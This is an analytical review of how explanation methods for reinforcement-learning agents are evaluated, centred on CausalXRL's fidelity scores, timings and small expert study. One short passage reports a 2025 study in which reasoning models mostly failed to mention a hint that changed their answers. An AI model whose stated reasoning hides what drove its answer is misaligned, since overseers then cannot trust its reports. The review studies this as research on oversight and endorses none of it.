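Suppose the CartPole agent has to push the cart left or right. The pole's angle has an arrow of weight 0.6, and its model gives a 90% chance of a push to the right. The cart's speed has an arrow of weight 0.2, and its model gives 30%. The weighted average is (0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 30) / 0.8 = 75%, so the prediction is a push to the right. The paper doesn't explain how to combine predictions when there are more than two actions, as in LunarLander, or how to handle negative weights.

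The comparison methods were a linear model and a single decision tree, which predict the action from the state features without a graph. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and the F1-score, which combines how often a method is right when it predicts an action with what share of that action's instances it finds.

| Environment | Variables | Accuracy: linear | Tree | CausalXRL | F1: linear | Tree | CausalXRL |
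|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 85.9 |

The tree was more accurate than CausalXRL on CartPole, by 2.7 percentage points, but CausalXRL was more accurate in the other three environments. Its biggest lead was on MicroRTS-Lite, where its error rate was 14.0% and the tree's was 19.7%. Zhang and colleagues report substantially larger gains in the more complex environments. The F1-scores fit this, but the accuracy lead over the tree was 3.6 points on LunarLander and only 1.9 on PongDuel. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so it is hard to tell whether a two-point lead is meaningful.

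### Where the advantage might come from

BART adds up many trees, and *bartMachine* (2013) explains that a sum of trees can capture interactions and additive effects better than a single tree can. CausalXRL might therefore beat one decision tree on a complicated task even if its graph were useless. The obvious comparison is with a BART model that uses all the state features and no graph, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. If that model also scored 86% on MicroRTS-Lite, the graph would have contributed nothing to the accuracy.

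The graph also constrains the predictions less than it seems to. Suppose there are eight state variables and the graph names three of them as parents of the action. Each parent's model uses that parent and the five variables that the graph treats as non-causes, so together the three models use all eight. If the graph missed a real cause, that variable would be among the five, and the models could still use it to predict well despite the error in the graph. Using the parents alone would be a harder test of the arrows, and replacing the weights with equal ones would show whether the weights matter.

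The score included only steps on which the action had at least one parent. The local model can't explain the action on the other steps, and the paper doesn't report how common they were. If the action had a parent on 700 of 1,000 steps and the model predicted it correctly on 86% of those, it would have been right on about 60% of all steps. The excluded steps may also have been harder to predict, since the system found no reliable influence on the action there.

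It is also unclear how the researchers divided the recorded steps between fitting and testing. They call the recordings a "hold-out dataset for training", which could refer to either use. Consecutive steps in a game are nearly identical, so if some were used for fitting and their neighbours for testing, a flexible method like BART could score better by remembering the steps it was fitted to.

The choice of agent and test steps can affect scores more than the choice of method. On LunarLander, a decision tree scored 85.1% here but only about 73% in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. That 12-point gap is more than twice CausalXRL's largest lead over the tree, so these scores can't be compared with those of the earlier systems.

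Zhang and colleagues left action influence models out of the comparison, partly because an arrow in MicroRTS can reflect many simultaneous orders. This is a good reason for MicroRTS, but a less convincing one for CartPole and LunarLander, where the agent takes one action at a time and Madumal and colleagues had already used their model to predict that action.

The largest gap is between the graphs that the researchers tested and the ones they showed to people. According to the paper, the tested graphs consist of the original state features and the actions. The MicroRTS graphs in the expert study consist of unit counts and have no action node, so this test can't be applied to them. (MicroRTS-Lite has 14 variables, which the paper doesn't list, while the full game's raw state has 6,912 numbers.) The 86.0% therefore doesn't measure the fidelity of the graphs that the experts used, which have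 no fidelity score.

### Building graphs faster than PC and FCI

Zhang and colleagues compared the speed of CausalXRL with that of two standard causal discovery methods, PC and FCI. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) describe both methods in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the pair is independent given some set of other variables, trying larger and larger sets. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. FCI works in much the same way but allows for unmeasured common causes, which takes additional tests.

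These are the average times over five runs, in seconds:

| Environment | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL was 17 to 46 times as fast as PC and 8 to 17 times as fast as FCI. The speedup mattered little in these tests, because a global graph has to be built only once and the slowest method took 23 seconds. It would matter more with dozens of variables, but the largest test had 14.

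In the table, FCI was faster than PC in every environment, which is odd because Averin and colleagues describe FCI's computational complexity as significantly higher. The two methods may have had different settings. For example, the popular software library causal-learn lets users limit the size of the sets that FCI tries but not those that PC tries, and such a limit could explain the result. Zhang and colleagues don't name their software or settings.

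CausalXRL's own times are also surprisingly short. The method fits a BART model for each ordered pair of variables, so 14 variables require 182 models. Half a second allows less than 3 milliseconds per model, which is very little time to repeatedly fit BART's default 200 trees to data from 200 episodes. The researchers may have used much smaller models or a small sample, or left the fitting out of the measurement.

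More importantly, they measured how long each method took but not whether its arrows were right. Yu and colleagues wrote an artificial environment with a known graph to check this, but CausalXRL has had no equivalent test, so we can't tell whether its faster method is less accurate. FCI takes longer partly because it allows for hidden common causes, which CausalXRL assumes don't exist.

Yu and colleagues' system, the closest rival, uses neither PC nor FCI and avoids the search through sets of variables that makes PC slow. A comparison with it would therefore have been more informative about the speed of causal explanations.

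### The expert study

The human study tested whether the graphs improve people's understanding of an agent and whether better understanding leads to more trust. Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people through a graduate student email list. Each had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years, and they averaged over 1,000 hours on games such as StarCraft II and Age of Empires II.

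The sessions took place over Zoom. Participants learned the rules of MicroRTS and the basics of causality, and all passed a quiz on the first attempt. They then watched a clip of the agent playing and, thinking aloud, wrote down the causal relationships they noticed. After that, they saw the global graph learned from the same gameplay and compared it with their own list. Counting how many relationships appeared in both the lists and the graph would have given a rough independent check on the graph, but the paper reports only comments from this part.

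In the next part, participants saw a game state and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. The study had a crossover design, so every participant answered some questions with the local causal model and different ones without it. When they had the local model, they couldn't look back at earlier states.

The paper describes the control condition inconsistently. According to the main text, participants could view earlier states and SHAP values, which are Shapley values calculated for a model's inputs. According to the appendix, they had "access only to the current game state" and the states they had previously observed. The main text is probably right, because one expert compared the causal model with SHAP. The discrepancy affects how to interpret the result, because the local model was compared either with another explanation method or with no explanation.

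Participants answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the local causal model and 4 of 8 in the control condition. The sample questions had six or eight options, so random guessing would get about one in eight right, and the experts evidently knew something useful without the graph.

### How strong is 8 against 4?

Zhang and colleagues don't report a significance test, but their counts are enough to run Fisher's exact test. Of the 16 answers, 4 were wrong. If the local model made no difference and the answers were independent, those 4 would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 16. There are 1,820 ways to place them, and in 70 of these all four are in the control condition, which gives a probability of 0.038. Doubling this to include an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.077.

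The same eight people answered under both conditions, so their answers weren't independent. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the analysis of a crossover study has to account for this. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the answers of people who were right under one condition and wrong under the other.

If each expert answered once per condition, which fits the totals, then four experts were wrong without the local model and none were wrong with it. Only those four provide evidence of a difference, and all four favour the local model. If the local model had no effect, this result would be as likely as four coin tosses all landing on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

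Fagerland and colleagues consider this exact version of the test too cautious. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which here subtracts the probability of the observed result, (1/2)⁴, from the p-value and gives 0.0625. They checked it for studies with 10 to 100 pairs, and this study has only eight.

| Test | Treats answers as | p |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | Independent | 0.077 |
| McNemar, exact | Paired | 0.125 |
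| McNemar, mid-p | Paired | 0.0625 |
| McNemar, large-sample approximation | Paired | 0.046 |

Only the last version falls below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and it relies on an approximation that is hard to trust with four informative people. The result is also fragile, because one mistake by one expert with the local model would have made the score 7 against 4, and Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.28.

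The local model may well have helped a great deal, since the observed difference is large, but eight answers are too few to establish the size of the benefit. A score of 8 out of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy between 63% and 100%, and a score of 4 out of 8 with one between 16% and 84%.

The researchers call the evidence "exploratory and suggestive" and add in a footnote that they didn't design the study for statistically powered comparisons. To justify the sample size, they cite *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which models how the number of problems found in a product increases with the number of testers. A handful of people can be enough to discover that a diagram is confusing, but measuring whether one diagram works better than another is a different task. For quantitative studies, a column by Nielsen (2000) directs readers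 to separate advice, which is to test 20 users.

Zhang and colleagues are less careful in their public summary for the conference, where they write that CausalXRL "produced useful explanations across several reinforcement learning tasks". People saw the explanations in only one of those tasks, MicroRTS.

### Reading the answer off the graph

The appendix contains two of the questions. If each expert answered one question per condition, these two may have been the only ones.

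In one situation, blue has a base and eight workers, and red has a base, a barracks and two workers. Participants had to choose the agent's plan to counteract red's production of Heavies. Seven of the eight options start with building a barracks and differ in which units come next, as in "Build a Barrack → Build more Ranged(s)". This situation closely resembles the paper's main example, which has a chain from blue barracks to blue Ranged units to red Heavies. Someone looking at a graph like that could find the matching option, which is also written with arrows, without thinking about the agent.

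The other question is which type of blue unit "would be affected first" if red had more Heavies. An arrow leaving red Heavies in the local model represents this kind of effect, so the question is close to asking what is in the diagram. It also has little to do with the agent's decisions, because Heavies could affect blue's units simply by destroying them.

The correct answers came from what later happened in the game, so a participant reading the graph could score well only if the graph was right. The 8 out of 8 result is therefore modest evidence that the local models matched the game in the situations tested. The researchers don't explain how they chose those situations. If they picked clear examples in which the graph and the outcome agreed, a perfect score would show only that the experts could read the graph.

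Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid this problem. They tested five ways of explaining text and data classifiers on 32 undergraduates. In one type of test, participants studied explanations for one set of cases and then predicted the classifier's output on new cases shown without explanations. The baseline was their accuracy after seeing the first set without explanations. Under these conditions, most of the methods had no clear benefit. One exception was LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case and raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on data about people's incomes. Madumal and colleagues had also tested people on new clips, and found much smaller gains than the jump from 4 to 8.

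A more recent experiment shows how misleading a leaked answer can be. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to predict a text classifier's output. They replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the language models would have to learn from the explanations. They then added a dummy explanation that named the category. It revealed nothing about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real explanation of the same type. The experiment didn't involve people or reinforcement learning, but a test of CausalXRL could easily include a dummy of this kind, as Poché and colleagues advise. One group of players could see a plain forecast, such as "blue will build Ranged units", instead of a graph. If they also got everything right, the causal structure would have added nothing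 to their predictions.

The study's stated aim was to improve understanding of how the agent makes decisions, and that understanding should still help when the graph is no longer there. Reading an answer off the graph is a reasonable way to use CausalXRL if the goal is to forecast the next few steps, because a person watching an agent would have the local model on the screen.

### Ratings and a puzzling loop

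After the prediction questions, the experts rated their agreement with statements about the graphs from 1 to 5. They rated the three statements about trust for the local models only.

| Statement | Global graph | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| The explanations included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
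| I am confident the agents will act in accordance with the explanations | | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | | 4.00 |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | | 4.75 |

The experts liked both kinds of graph. With only eight experts, the difference between averages of 4.50 and 4.63 amounts to one expert answering one point higher. The ratings differed more on whether the graphs contained enough information, perhaps because the global graph's arrows have no weights or signs. One expert, E5, thought it sensible to leave the effects out because averages over many situations can mislead, but added that users might still want a general idea of the effects' direction.

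The paper gives no ratings for SHAP or the game history to compare these with. The ratings also can't show that understanding increased trust, because the study didn't measure trust before the experts saw the explanations. Two of the three trust statements are mainly about whether the explanations match the agent, so an expert could agree with both and still think the agent plays badly. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them, which is another reason not to substitute high ratings for a larger prediction test.

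The comments are more informative about how people use the graphs. E4 said discovering both sides' strategies would normally take a lot of time and observation. E8 said the arrows gave more confidence than SHAP in predicting the agent's next moves. E2 expected beginners to pick up the system quickly, though the study included none.

E5's experience suggests this may be optimistic. E5 had trouble understanding the loop between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units. After the experimenter explained it, E5 compared the sizes of the two effects and saw the loop as "a tradeoff rather than a contradiction". Zhang and colleagues conclude that users may need guidance to work out what a graph implies for the game.

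The guidance in this case was the researchers' interpretation, and nobody had ruled out other possible causes of the loop. An expert with years of experience accepted the explanation as "clear and valid" but had no way to check whether the agent was really making that trade-off.

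## What the graphs represent and how well fidelity has been tested

CausalXRL's fidelity score comes from different graphs than the ones its experts used. Such mismatches between test and explanation are common. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating explanations. The designers of the six systems each chose their own criteria.

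| System | Variables | What an arrow or cause means | What it describes | Sense of "level" | Fidelity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | Quantities in the game, such as barracks | Under the labelled action, one quantity helps determine another | The world | Coarseness of the variables | Predicting the action |
| Distal explanations | The same, plus a later action | The same arrows, with a tree that gives the conditions for acting | The world and a copy of the policy | Distance in time | Predicting the action, with the tree alone |
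| MeanRESP | State factors, or rewards, probabilities and state values | Changing the value, perhaps along with others, changes the action | The policy, or the computation behind it | Component of the decision problem | Exactness by construction |
| Causal world model | State, action and next state | One variable helps to predict another when all the rest are known | The world | Distance in time | Recovering a known graph |
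| CEMA | Other vehicles' behaviour and the car's rewards | The feature accompanies the action across simulated futures | The policy, run in a simulator | Component of the decision problem | Agreement with experts |
| CausalXRL | Unit counts | A higher count now shifts the next change in another count | A mixture of the world and the agents' habits | Scope, global or local | Predicting the action, on other graphs |

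In the two StarCraft II systems, the graph's arrows describe the game, but the systems are tested on guesses about the player. CEMA's comparison with experts depends on how accurately the experts diagnosed the planner. In other cases, researchers can check whether an explanatory model predicts the agent's actions, predicts what the agent does after an intervention, recovers a known graph, or is exact by construction.

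### An agent that mostly harvests

Suppose an agent harvests on 800 of 1,000 steps, builds on 150 and attacks on 50. One model ignores the state and always predicts "harvest". Another uses the state and correctly predicts 80% of each kind of action.

| Action | Steps | Correct, always "harvest" | Correct, model that uses the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Build | 150 | 0 | 120 |
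| Attack | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

Both models score 80%, although the first always predicts the agent's most common action. Averaging the accuracies for the three kinds of action gives the first model 33% and the second 80%.

Always predicting the same action can still produce a high F1-score. For tasks with more than two actions, Zhang and colleagues use a weighted version in which common actions count for more, so always predicting "harvest" would score 71% here. Their comparison with a decision tree is more informative, since a tree that uses the state should usually beat a constant guess.

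Real agents can favor one action even more heavily. In a dataset from the game Flappy Bird, the agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing, so always guessing "do nothing" would be right about 91% of the time. A surrogate with 90% accuracy might seem faithful, but it would be less accurate than that guess.

Even so, there is a good case for action prediction. It needs only a recording, so it is very easy to run. It also lets researchers compare trees, equations and graphs directly, provided they test them on the same agent and the same steps. Madumal and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't predict the agent's next action is of no use to a person. Qing and colleagues cite a definition by Kim and colleagues that goes further, equating explainability with how consistently people can predict a model's results.

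A low fidelity score is a serious objection to any model of when the agent acts. If a surrogate missed every attack, nobody should trust its account of why the agent attacks. A low score matters less for a graph of the world, which can be correct without predicting what the agent does. For example, a correct account of how umbrellas keep robots dry can't predict the behaviour of a robot that fetches an umbrella whenever it has no coffee. An explanation of the policy must predict the agent's actions, but a model can predict them very well and still name the wrong cause.

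### The warning light

Suppose an agent controls a pump and stops it whenever the motor is hot. A warning light on the control panel is correct in 98% of 1,000 recorded steps. The motor is hot in 200 of the steps, and the light is on in 190 of those. The light is also on in 10 of the 800 steps when the motor is not hot.

A surrogate with the rule "stop when the light is on" matches the agent on 980 steps. An engineer disconnects the light and changes nothing else to test whether the agent uses it.

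| Condition | Accuracy of "stop when the motor is hot" | Accuracy of "stop when the light is on" |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 100% | 98% |
| Light always off | 100% | 80% |
| Light always on | 100% | 20% |

With the light off, the surrogate never predicts a stop, so it misses all 200. It still scores 80% because the pump runs on 80% of steps.

Zhang and colleagues intend their graphs to be "behaviorally faithful to the policy over collected trajectories". The warning-light surrogate meets that standard almost perfectly.

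The recording contains some evidence against the surrogate, which is wrong on all 20 steps where the light and the motor disagree. These errors are easy to miss in an average over 1,000 steps, so scoring such steps separately would help. If the light and the motor had never disagreed, it would have been impossible to distinguish the two rules from any recording of this agent.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the agent relies on the light, while the surrogate uses the motor's temperature. The surrogate again scores 98%, and its explanation is that the agent stops the pump because the motor is hot. This would reassure an engineer, but when the bulb fails, the agent won't stop the pump and the motor will burn out.

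Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this kind of error in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's recorded choices. In their example, a car's dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A program that sees the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the indicator and ignore a pedestrian in the road. It then fails when it drives, because the indicator stays off until the program brakes. A program trained with the dashboard covered would drive better, despite having less information.

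They reproduced the problem in benchmark tasks by letting the imitator see the expert's previous action. To address it, they considered many possible sets of causes, then narrowed them down by letting the imitator act or by asking the expert what to do in selected states.

Fitting a surrogate to an agent is also imitation learning, with the agent as the expert. The decision tree in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* could therefore learn to rely on a warning light in the same way. A surrogate only predicts and never controls anything, so this mistake may not cause a crash that would expose it.

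However, the remedy is much easier to apply to a surrogate. Human experts can answer only a limited number of questions, but researchers can get a trained agent's action for any state with very little computation. MeanRESP already finds causes by querying the agent in this way.

### Changing something and watching the agent

Researchers had used saliency maps, which are heat maps that highlight the parts of an image with the most influence on a network's output, to explain how agents play Atari games. In the 2020 paper *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen found that these explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned some of them into testable hypotheses, then tested those by intervening on the games.

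In Breakout, for example, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A saliency map that highlights the area around a tunnel through the bricks might suggest that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways, but it didn't reliably follow. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour. Yu and colleagues cite this work as a reason to explain an agent with the same model that helped train it.

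Later studies intervened elsewhere. The 2025 study of the Sokoban agent altered the plans inside the network, and Kekić and colleagues randomly shifted an agent's actions. The right place to intervene depends on what the explanation describes.

| What the researcher changes | What the researcher then observes | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent can see, such as the number of enemy soldiers | The agent's action | A claim about the policy |
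| The agent's action | What happens next in the game | A claim about the world |
| The network's internal activity | The agent's action | A claim about the computation inside the agent |
| The reward, followed by new training | The new policy | A claim about how training shaped the policy |

Of the six systems' designers, only Zhang and colleagues report changing an agent's actions to check a prediction from one of their graphs. Their single trial tested a claim about the game, so it doesn't show why the agent would choose to produce Heavies.

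Interventions can also mislead, because they can create situations the agent has never met. A hot motor with a dead warning light is an ordinary fault, but an army of fifty with no barracks may never occur in play, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it normally decides. An intervention test should therefore check that the altered states resemble ones the agent could reach.

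### The metrics in XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, automated this sort of test. Their benchmark covers methods that score how important each feature of the state is to the agent's action. It includes seven such methods and six games, and has four metrics for fidelity. (The metric called AIM has nothing to do with action influence models, which often go by the same abbreviation.)

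| Metric | Change to the state | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Replace the most important features with a reference value, such as zero | How often the action stays the same | Lower |
| AUM | Replace the least important features in the same way | How often the action stays the same | Higher |
| PGI | Add a little random noise to the most important features | Average change in the model's output | Higher |
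| PGU | Add noise to the least important features | Average change in the model's output | Lower |

For example, suppose a method ranks the pole's angle as the most important feature in CartPole. Replacing the angle should change many of the agent's actions, and replacing the lowest-ranked feature should change few. The benchmark repeats this test for the top one, two, three features and so on, and combines the results into a single number.

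These metrics test the agent's own responses, so they can detect a case like the warning light, which recorded data would miss. But they don't always agree. On CartPole, the researchers' own method, TabularSHAP, had the best AIM and AUM of the seven methods, at 0.134 and 0.960. Yet its PGI was 0.452 and its PGU was 0.522, so adding noise to the features it ranked as important affected the output less than adding noise to the ones it ranked as unimportant.

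Xiong and colleagues blame the noise, which they say lacks a solid theoretical basis. Replacing features with zeros has problems too. In CartPole, an angle of zero means the pole is perfectly upright, so the replacement gives the agent false information about the angle instead of removing it. In a strategy game, zero barracks would be just as misleading.

In Flappy Bird, replacing the features that six of the seven methods ranked as important left the action unchanged more often than replacing those they ranked as unimportant. This result comes from the paper's table; the text describes the comparison the other way round. Only TabularSHAP ranked the features in a useful order by this test. The researchers link the other methods' failure to how rarely the agent flaps.

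The scoring rules also favour methods that can produce negative importance scores. Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by signed value and by absolute value, then kept the better result. Two of the methods, SARFA and Perturbation Saliency, produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and they can't benefit from this choice.

The fifth metric, relative input stability, measures whether similar states get similar explanations. For a state x with explanation eₓ, it is

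RIS = max over nearby x′ of ‖(eₓ − eₓ′) / eₓ‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when the two states are nearly identical. Suppose there is one feature, which changes by 1%, and its importance goes from 0.40 to 0.44, a change of 10%. The ratio is 10, and RIS is the largest such ratio among the nearby states.

Low values are better, but a method that gave the same explanation for every state would score a perfect zero. Some explanations should also change abruptly. An agent that trains marines until it has 18 units and then attacks, for example, has different reasons for acting at 17 units than at 18.

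### Applying the metrics to causal graphs

All four fidelity metrics need a ranking of variables by how much they matter to the action. The graphs in CausalXRL's action-prediction test have weighted arrows into an action node, so researchers could rank that node's parents by weight and apply the metrics directly. This would test those arrows better than the published test, which also uses other variables.

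The graphs for StarCraft II, Build-Marine and MicroRTS have no arrows into the agent's choice of action, so the metrics have nothing to rank. An equivalent test would have to change one quantity in the game, such as the number of barracks, and measure the effect on another.

The stability formula doesn't suit sparse graphs either. It divides by the original explanation, and a missing arrow has a weight of zero. If an arrow appears when the state changes slightly, the relative change is infinite or undefined. Counting the arrows that appear or disappear would make more sense.

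A more useful test of a global graph is whether its arrows reappear in new data. Zhang and colleagues' threshold comparison can't show this, because every version of the graph came from the same fitted trees. They would need to refit the trees to a new set of games, preferably several times, and report how often each arrow reappeared.

Xiong and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from outside the benchmark. In the combat game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, trained bots attacked twice before using a special move that should have followed the first attack. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to the move being unavailable. Engineers traced the unavailability to a bug that made the game treat a bot as off the ground after an attack. Fixing the bug changed the feature that the explanation had identified, and the bots then learned the correct sequence, as expected. This is only one case, and the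 bots had further training, but few explanations in this literature have passed a test even this strong.

### Explanations in words

An explanation written as a sentence is harder to test than a list of importance scores, because somebody has to decide what the sentence implies. For example, "The car changed lanes because vehicle 1 was slow" implies that the car would have stayed in its lane behind a faster vehicle, but not how much faster that vehicle would have to be.

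In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by introducing the cause themselves. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning usually gave other grounds for the answer. The hint was like the warning light, except that the researchers knew the model was using it.

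These models were explaining their own answers, whereas in AXIS a language model explains the decisions of a separate planner. The language model has no reasons of its own for those decisions that it could leave out, but it can still misreport what the simulations showed. The published scores for AXIS don't directly measure whether the planner's choice depended on the causes given in the explanation.

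The simulator would make such a test straightforward. Researchers could remove each vehicle that the final explanation names as a cause and see whether the car behaves differently. This would reveal false causes, and repeating it for the vehicles the explanation leaves out would reveal missing ones. AXIS already gives the language model a command for removing vehicles while it generates the explanation, and researchers could use the same command to test the final explanation.

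### Comparing arrows with a known graph

Yu and colleagues' system is the only one of the six whose learned arrows have been compared with a complete graph known in advance. In such a test, an arrow from a coincidental variable counts as an error, however well that variable predicts. But a method that does well on the test can still produce wrong graphs later, as this one did when it left out the arrow from workers to money.

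Base rates also matter, because most possible arrows don't exist. Suppose 26 of 100 possible arrows are real, and a method finds 20 of them and adds 5 false ones. It is right about 89 of the 100, but it misses 23% of the real arrows, and 20% of the arrows it draws are false. Those two error rates are more useful to someone reading the graph than the 89% accuracy.

The rules of a real game determine some of the arrows that a correct causal graph should contain. For instance, barracks produce soldiers, and workers bring in money. Researchers could list these arrows in advance and count how many appear in the learned graph, but they have mostly noticed missing arrows afterwards.

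A theorem in Yu and colleagues' appendix shows that, under its assumptions, the environment's graph is the same whichever policy produced the data. Another check could therefore compare graphs learned from agents with different policies. A difference would indicate too little data or a false assumption. CausalXRL's graphs, by contrast, should differ between agents, because some of their arrows reflect an agent's preferences. Comparing graphs from several agents could help separate those arrows from the ones that follow from the environment's rules.

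Researchers could also test explanations of a policy against a known answer by writing the agent themselves. For example, they could write two agents that build barracks under different conditions and check whether a system's explanations reflect the difference. The evaluation of CEMA comes closest, since its designers and experts knew how the planner worked, but they didn't build a specific reason into the planner and check whether CEMA found it.

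### What exactness guarantees

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues prove that, for a problem with a fixed number of steps, their graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the reasoning that selects the action. They first unroll the problem into layers, with a separate copy of a state for each step at which the agent could reach it. They then show that the causal graph maps onto the unrolled problem with its arrows intact. A quantity that plays no part in the calculation has no arrow, so something that merely coincides with the action, such as a warning light, can't appear as a cause.

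Exact answers also help in judging approximate ones. Nashed and colleagues analysed the error rate of the sampled version of MeanRESP, which would be much harder to do for a method with no correct answer to compare against.

However, the guarantee applies to value iteration, the calculation that the equations in the richer graph follow. A designer could reach the same policy by trial and error and store it as a table of states and actions, without rewards or transition probabilities. The graph would still correctly show why those actions are the best ones, although the agent never performed value iteration. The state-factor version avoids this problem because it uses only the policy's action in each state.

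The difference becomes serious when training falls short of the best policy. The calculation in the graph may then lead to a different action from the one the agent takes, and the explanation will exactly describe a decision the agent didn't make. Comparing the two actions would reveal the error, so the action-prediction test can be useful even for a method backed by a proof.

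## Whether the explanations help people diagnose and oversee agents

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if someone can act on it, and an explanation can satisfy people without helping them. If the pump agent relies on its warning light, for example, a supervisor may be satisfied with the explanation that the agent stops the pump because the motor is hot, and may be able to predict nearly every action from it. But that explanation gives the supervisor no reason to check the bulb or have the agent retrained.

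The table shows which of four separate outcomes the human studies of the six systems measured: whether people liked an explanation, could predict the agent's next action, could find what was wrong with the agent, and could intervene well.

| System | Liking or trust | Predicting | Finding a fault | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | 120 people | The same 120 | – | – |
| Distal explanations | 90 people | The same 90 | – | One scenario: choosing a move to help the agent |
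| MeanRESP | 189 and 199 people | – | – | Some said whether they would take over, with no right answer |
| Causal world model | – | – | – | – |
| CEMA | 200 people | – | – | – |
| CausalXRL | 8 experts | The same 8 | – | – |

None of these studies asked people to find a fault, and almost none tested whether people could intervene. Designers have sometimes used their own graphs for diagnosis, as Yu and colleagues did with the missing arrow from workers to money, but they already knew both the game and the method. The closest evidence on diagnosis comes from studies of explanations that are not causal graphs.

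### What people like and what helps them predict

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car on a highway. The policy could be written exactly as a small decision tree. Participants saw it as a tree, a program or one of two text versions, and predicted the car's next few actions before and after seeing it.

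Participants rated text as significantly more usable than the tree (p < 0.05), but the tree helped them predict the car's behaviour significantly better (p < 0.001). All the formats described the same policy, so the difference can't be due to fidelity. Turning causes into a sentence, as CEMA does, may therefore improve a system's ratings while making its explanations less useful. Participants' computer science experience and whether the car crashed in the introductory video also affected the results.

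### Measures of what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", meaning its ability to affect what people do. They accept that ratings show what people prefer, but ratings can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it. Researchers also often declare an explanation successful on ratings alone, without testing it for its intended purpose. Gyevnar and Towers propose alternatives for debugging, where a developer examines an agent before or after deployment, and for teamwork, where people and agents work together.

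| Purpose | Measure | What the person has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and explains little about long tasks |
| Debugging | Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
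| Debugging | Counterfactual policy | Identify a change to the situation that would change the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teamwork | Task completion | Finish a task with the agent | Teams can do well without explanations |
| Teamwork | Conflict | Avoid blocking the agent or duplicating its work | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Answer a question or finish a task | Very noisy |

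A measure doesn't work if the explanation contains the answer. An action influence model's explanations end with the agent's goal, such as destroying more units, so they would get a perfect score on goal prediction by stating whatever goal the model's author put in the graph. The counterfactual measure has the same problem when the explanations are themselves counterfactuals. To apply it fairly to MeanRESP or CEMA, evaluators would explain one situation and ask about another.

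### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the goal measure in a study with 100 people, reported in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different reward. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and the third for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to get caught quickly.

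Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | Ease of identifying the goal, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
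| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
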